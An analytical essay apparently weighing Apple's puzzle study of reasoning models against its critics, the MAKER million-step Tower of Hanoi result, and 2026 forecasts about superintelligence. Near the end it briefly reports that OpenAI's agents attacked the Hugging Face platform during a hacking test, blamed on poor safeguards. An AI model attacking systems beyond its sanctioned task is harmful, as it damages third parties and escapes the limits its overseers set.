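Apple responded to this objection with an experiment on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token it rates most likely. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at that setting, at eight disks instead of nine. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that random sampling over long answers was not the main cause.

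The experiment rules out unlucky picks, but the model can still make mistakes because the option it rates most likely can be wrong. At temperature zero, a model should also give nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, and Apple used only one starting arrangement for each puzzle size, so a single wrong answer looks like a total collapse. That may be why R1 collapsed at four blocks in Blocks World at temperature zero, when with ordinary sampling it solved 44.1% of attempts at that size and did not collapse until 30.

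Apple's short puzzles are a much better answer to the objection about length. A model would have to get almost a quarter of its trips wrong to fail an 11-trip River Crossing 95% of the time through independent slips, and that is too many to call occasional. Claude's first error there typically came at move four.

### Planning a task and carrying it out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the fullest study of accumulating errors, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning from execution. They argued that Apple had mistaken bad execution for bad reasoning, because the models had the plan and followed it correctly for many steps before going wrong.

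They began by turning the arithmetic round. If p^H = s, then the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is right 99% of the time per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short questions, lets the model complete a task ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues knew that neither assumption is quite true, and they measured what happens in practice.

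Their task needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. It then receives words, and must look up their numbers and keep a running total. With one word per turn and no thinking allowed, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, although there was hardly any room to improve on a single step.

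Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. At turn 100 of conversations of the same length, the model made more mistakes when its history contained more of them. Very large models coped well with a long but correct history but did worse after one full of errors. Models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to their old answers when working on a new turn.

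Claude's performance may have fallen faster than the table predicts because its early errors led to more errors, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Claude was using thinking, which removed this effect in tests by Sinha and colleagues. However, those tests ran across separate turns, while in Apple's experiment the model wrote one long answer with all its earlier moves in view.

Their last test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, Claude made about one error in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,800, a difference in accuracy per step of about 0.04 percentage points.

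A running total is easier to track than a Hanoi position, because the numbers can be added in any order and no step can be illegal. The researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and again found that thinking greatly extended what models could do. They said that success on such tasks is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Their account fits the Tower of Hanoi fairly well but not River Crossing, where Claude went wrong almost immediately and showed no sign of having a plan to execute.

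The results for Checker Jumping are less clear. Some critics had argued that supplying the Hanoi algorithm made no difference because the models had already learned it, so Apple repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the procedure Apple supplied still required the model to search for the solution, and the number of positions it may have to try grows exponentially with the number of checkers.

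Apple could have given the models a procedure for the checker puzzle that required no search. With four checkers a side, the colours take turns to make 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves, and the colour whose turn it is always has only one legal move. If models had failed when given this procedure, the result would have shown much more about their ability to execute steps.

### What is left of the finding

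The objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, and Apple accepted it in practice. The token limit is a fair objection to the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 disks or more, but it doesn't explain what happened at eight. The models' giving up probably explains much of what happened from nine disks upward, including the drop in thinking text that Apple took for a fundamental limit. Accumulating errors must account for part of the collapse on Hanoi, though Claude's accuracy fell too steeply for a constant error rate. The program for 15 disks shows that models have learned the method, which hardly anyone doubted.

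Marcus's practical worry also still applies. A user who watched a model solve the Tower of Hanoi with six disks would have had no warning that it would fail with eight.

The small puzzles are the strongest part of the paper. In early 2025, several leading reasoning models could not get three pairs across a river in 11 trips. Neither the length of the answer nor a few careless moves can explain that real failure to work something out from stated rules, and Chan's experiment with the names suggests that when models succeeded, they relied partly on memory. But the failure was limited to particular models on a particular puzzle, which Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have solved within months, so it is a poor basis for calling the limit fundamental.

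## What later AI systems did and what that says about the forecast

A fundamental limit in reasoning models would support Mims's forecast only if it mattered for general intelligence and nobody got around it soon. Marcus made a serious case that it matters. Later systems provide the best evidence on whether anyone can get around it.

### From a failed puzzle to AGI

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the family of systems that includes language models, handle cases like those in their training data but tend to fail on cases unlike them. He first showed this with simple mathematics and sentence prediction. In 1999 he published an experiment in which seven-month-old babies extrapolated in a way that the networks of the time could not. He saw the same weakness in Apple's results on models with extra training in reasoning. He wrote that if a billion-dollar system can't do a puzzle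 that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved with AI in 1957, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward example for this argument. As Marcus himself pointed out, the web is full of free code that solves it, so the puzzle is familiar from the training data and only the length of the answer is unusual. River Crossing fits the argument better, since models did worse when the characters had unfamiliar names.

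Marcus's conclusion is also narrower than the headline on Mims's column. He denied that language models are "a direct route" to the kind of AGI that would transform society for the good. He thought other kinds of neural network might eventually do better, especially ones that work well with symbolic programs, and he gave no date. Someone could accept this and still expect a hybrid system to reach AGI within a few years. Because Marcus wants AGI to be as reliable as a calculator, a system could outdo people at most intellectual work and still not meet his standard.

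Chan, whose reruns of the puzzles had produced evidence for both sides, replied that failures on toy problems don't justify conclusions about reasoning in general. He pointed to sixty years of claims about what neural networks can never do. In the late 1960s, for instance, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it. Chan also rejected the idea that a system either reasons or merely matches patterns. He argued that people rely on learned shortcuts too, and that the important question is how well the shortcuts carry over to new problems.

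The fall of earlier barriers suggests that the next one may fall too, but doesn't guarantee it. Chan's demands on anyone who claims a lasting limit are more useful. They should present a strong trend or a proof instead of a few toy problems, explain why the limit matters for what models already do well, and give a reason to think researchers won't overcome it. Mims offered little on the last point. Chan suggested some better candidates for a lasting limit: companies can't keep exponentially increasing the computing power they use for training for very long, models' answers can shift with the wording of a question, and models remain unreliable. Mims's column would have been stronger if he had built it on those.

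### Twenty disks without a mistake

Five months after the column, a system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it around GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and described it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The model had no tools and wrote no program to generate the moves.

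MAKER sent the model a separate request for each move, with a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the software put that position into the next request. So the model never had to work with a long record of its own earlier moves.

It still made mistakes, on the order of one in a thousand answers. At that rate it would have almost no chance of getting through a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had it answer each question several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same one, the chance that the right answer wins is

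p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Each vote raises the right answer's lead over its rival by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. Swapping right and wrong votes pairs each winning sequence with a losing one. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the losing one. Wins and losses therefore occur in the ratio p^k to (1 − p)^k, which gives the formula. Assuming a single wrong answer is pessimistic, because different wrong answers would split the vote.

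Small increases in k make an enormous difference over a million moves. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 without an error.

| Lead required (k) | Model right 99% of the time | Model right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. With k = 8, even a model that was wrong one time in ten would have about a 98% chance of finishing.

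The formula works only if the model is right more than half the time on every move. If it were usually wrong on some move, extra votes would make the error more certain. The votes must also be independent. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. They also threw out badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, because these were usually a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate rose to around one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Despite these precautions, one of the million moves took 18 rounds of voting.

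They also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, whereas Claude's error rate in Apple's experiment must have risen. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that Claude struggled because it had to handle a long answer in one go, since a position with 20 disks is not much harder to read than one with eight.

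In MAKER, people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the model only applied a rule to a position. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can work out how to solve a problem. Meyerson and colleagues said they were testing execution, not "insights", and that nobody yet knows which important problems will be hard to break into such small steps. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had the model break the problem into steps, with promising results. River Crossing, Apple's best evidence, is a different sort of problem because the solver has to look ahead to find a safe order of trips.

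Their suggestion that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for superintelligent systems goes far beyond what they showed, which is that a weak model plus some simple software can do over a million steps of a puzzle with a known solution method. Stronger models, working alone, had failed at 255 steps. The failures on long Hanoi puzzles are therefore almost no evidence of a lasting limit on AI systems.

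Programmers had meanwhile found a much cruder way to get reliable work from an unreliable model. In his January 9, 2026 column, *Our AI Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*, Mims described how users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written a small program that repeatedly asks the AI to improve the code it has already written. Mims reported that this could produce finished, bug-free programs without human intervention.

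### Reasoning models and new mathematics

Mims had reported Marcus's view that reasoning models were a dead end. That view became very hard to maintain in 2026, when OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda (2026) noted in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the problem had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s, and that only three years earlier OpenAI had described its models as good at grade-school math.

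In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quoted Alpöge's note of November 20, which said he found the proof "working with Claude" and that the method extended to a more general version of the hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reported that by November 21 the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had full confidence in the proof. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's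 *AI #196* (2026).

The models can't have copied these solutions from training data, because the solutions didn't exist yet. The models may still run on a huge collection of shortcuts, as Mims had suggested, since a proof doesn't reveal how the system that found it works. But if shortcuts can settle a 167-year-old problem, we can no longer infer much about the models' limits from their use of shortcuts.

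Lean also shows how unusual Apple's test conditions were. A single invalid step makes a Lean proof fail, just as one illegal move made a Hanoi answer wrong. But a model working with Lean can find out which step failed and try again, while Apple's models had to get the whole list of moves right without feedback.

Marcus could reasonably reply that a language model paired with a proof checker is the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. If Claude used the checker while searching for the Riemann proof, and not just to confirm it, that would support his view but not the column's, because a hybrid that companies can already build gives no reason to think superintelligence is far away. A better reason for caution is that Claude found the proof with a mathematician, Alpöge, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

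### Progress outside coding and mathematics

Mims exempted coding and mathematics from his claim that progress was slowing, so even the Riemann proof doesn't contradict it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader test, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend with a record 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score by November 19, when Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) summed up the month's releases. Progress on the index sped up, but the index includes coding and mathematics, so gains in those subjects could hide weaker progress elsewhere.

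Mims's reporting suggests that everyday uses improved too. Ram Bala, who teaches AI at Santa Clara University, told Mims in January 2026 that chatbots had been too finicky and error-prone for most people two years earlier. He said they were now ready for general use because they hallucinated less and worked better with other software. Bala runs a company that builds AI applications, so he has an interest in saying so. His example was an app that answers fruit growers' questions using scientific papers and advice from professional agronomists.

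Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, explained the unevenness better than Mims had. He argued that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because all three have plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Writing lacks these, and so does curing cancer, which requires experiments on living things that can take years to respond. A more intelligent system might choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

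If Mukunda is right, Apple's puzzles were unlikely to reveal a lasting limit, because a company that wanted its models to solve them could generate and check as many practice puzzles as it liked.

Mukunda also argued that intelligence achieves less and less as other resources run short. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project's famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would quickly transform medicine or industry, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build it soon, because much of AI research is coding, where feedback is fast. Mukunda himself cited Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merge. But research also requires experiments on large models, and these need computing power that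 intelligence alone can't supply.

### Where the forecasts stand

Altman's smaller prediction about novel insights in 2026 has already come true, since new proofs of famous conjectures surely qualify.

People still disagree widely about superintelligence. In his November 19 newsletter, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its dangers, thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added, "We also might not." Mukunda cited a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, which gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. That estimate assumes that companies have fully automated the research and that the gains shrink as software approaches its limits.

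The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport rejected such forecasts in September, after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thought that if it is possible, it is many key innovations away, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He also dismissed as a trope from the 1960s the idea that AI systems will program better versions of themselves.

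The idea of runaway self-improvement is old, but that doesn't make it wrong, and it has more support now that models write most of the code at one leading laboratory. Newport also didn't say which innovations are missing, so it is hard to know what would count as progress towards them. Mims's column has the same gap, although Newport's dissent doesn't depend on puzzles as the column does. Newport's request for technical detail from people who predict runaway self-improvement is stronger, because a model that writes most of a company's code may still leave the hardest decisions to people.

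### What Mims has written since

Mims has become more enthusiastic about using AI without changing his mind about superintelligence. In the January column, he wrote that the spread of AI "isn't a story of AI turning into a superhuman intelligence that replaces workers". He argued that AI was still mainly a tool that enhances people's abilities, and that most people were using only a fraction of what it could already do. The next day Mims (2026) wrote in his newsletter that AI won't take your job, though it might make you marginally more productive, and called this his "First Law of AI". His book *How to AI* came out later that month. The publisher's description on NetGalley (2026) calls AI "merely software" that is great at some things and "(at least right now)" terrible at others.

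In March he was clearer about his timescale. IT Brew's *What's the best way to adapt to AI?* (2026) asked him whether companies would soon replace the software they pay for with programs their employees made by instructing an AI. He replied that every new technology is a little different, but "never fundamentally different, not on the time scale of a few years". He pointed to practical obstacles, such as who owns the data and who can keep it secure.

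This argument about adoption is better than the one from puzzles because it doesn't depend on the models being bad at reasoning. Companies can take years to change how they work after a technology arrives, and that would also be true of superintelligence, at least if people were still making the changes.

Mims's advice about trust has stayed the same. One law in his book is not to trust AI and always to verify its work, and he told SmartBrief, in *“How To AI” author Christopher Mims makes AI approachable for business leaders*, that people must review its output because "hallucination never goes away". Checking makes sense even when a model rarely errs, because users can't tell in advance which answer will be wrong.

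But he now worries about AI's abilities as well as its limits. He told IT Brew that AI had become a huge cybersecurity threat, because breaking into a network takes persistence, and a tireless system doesn't need to be very smart to do it. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test. Newport blamed the attack on reckless experiments with poor safeguards.

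On March 24, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a remark by Mims about people who let AI agents run their computers. Mims thought the decision to "give AI total control of my computer and therefore my entire life" would look very foolish in retrospect. He compared these people to the television host Jimmy Fallon holding up a picture of his Bored Ape, one of the digital collectibles that celebrities promoted during the cryptocurrency boom.
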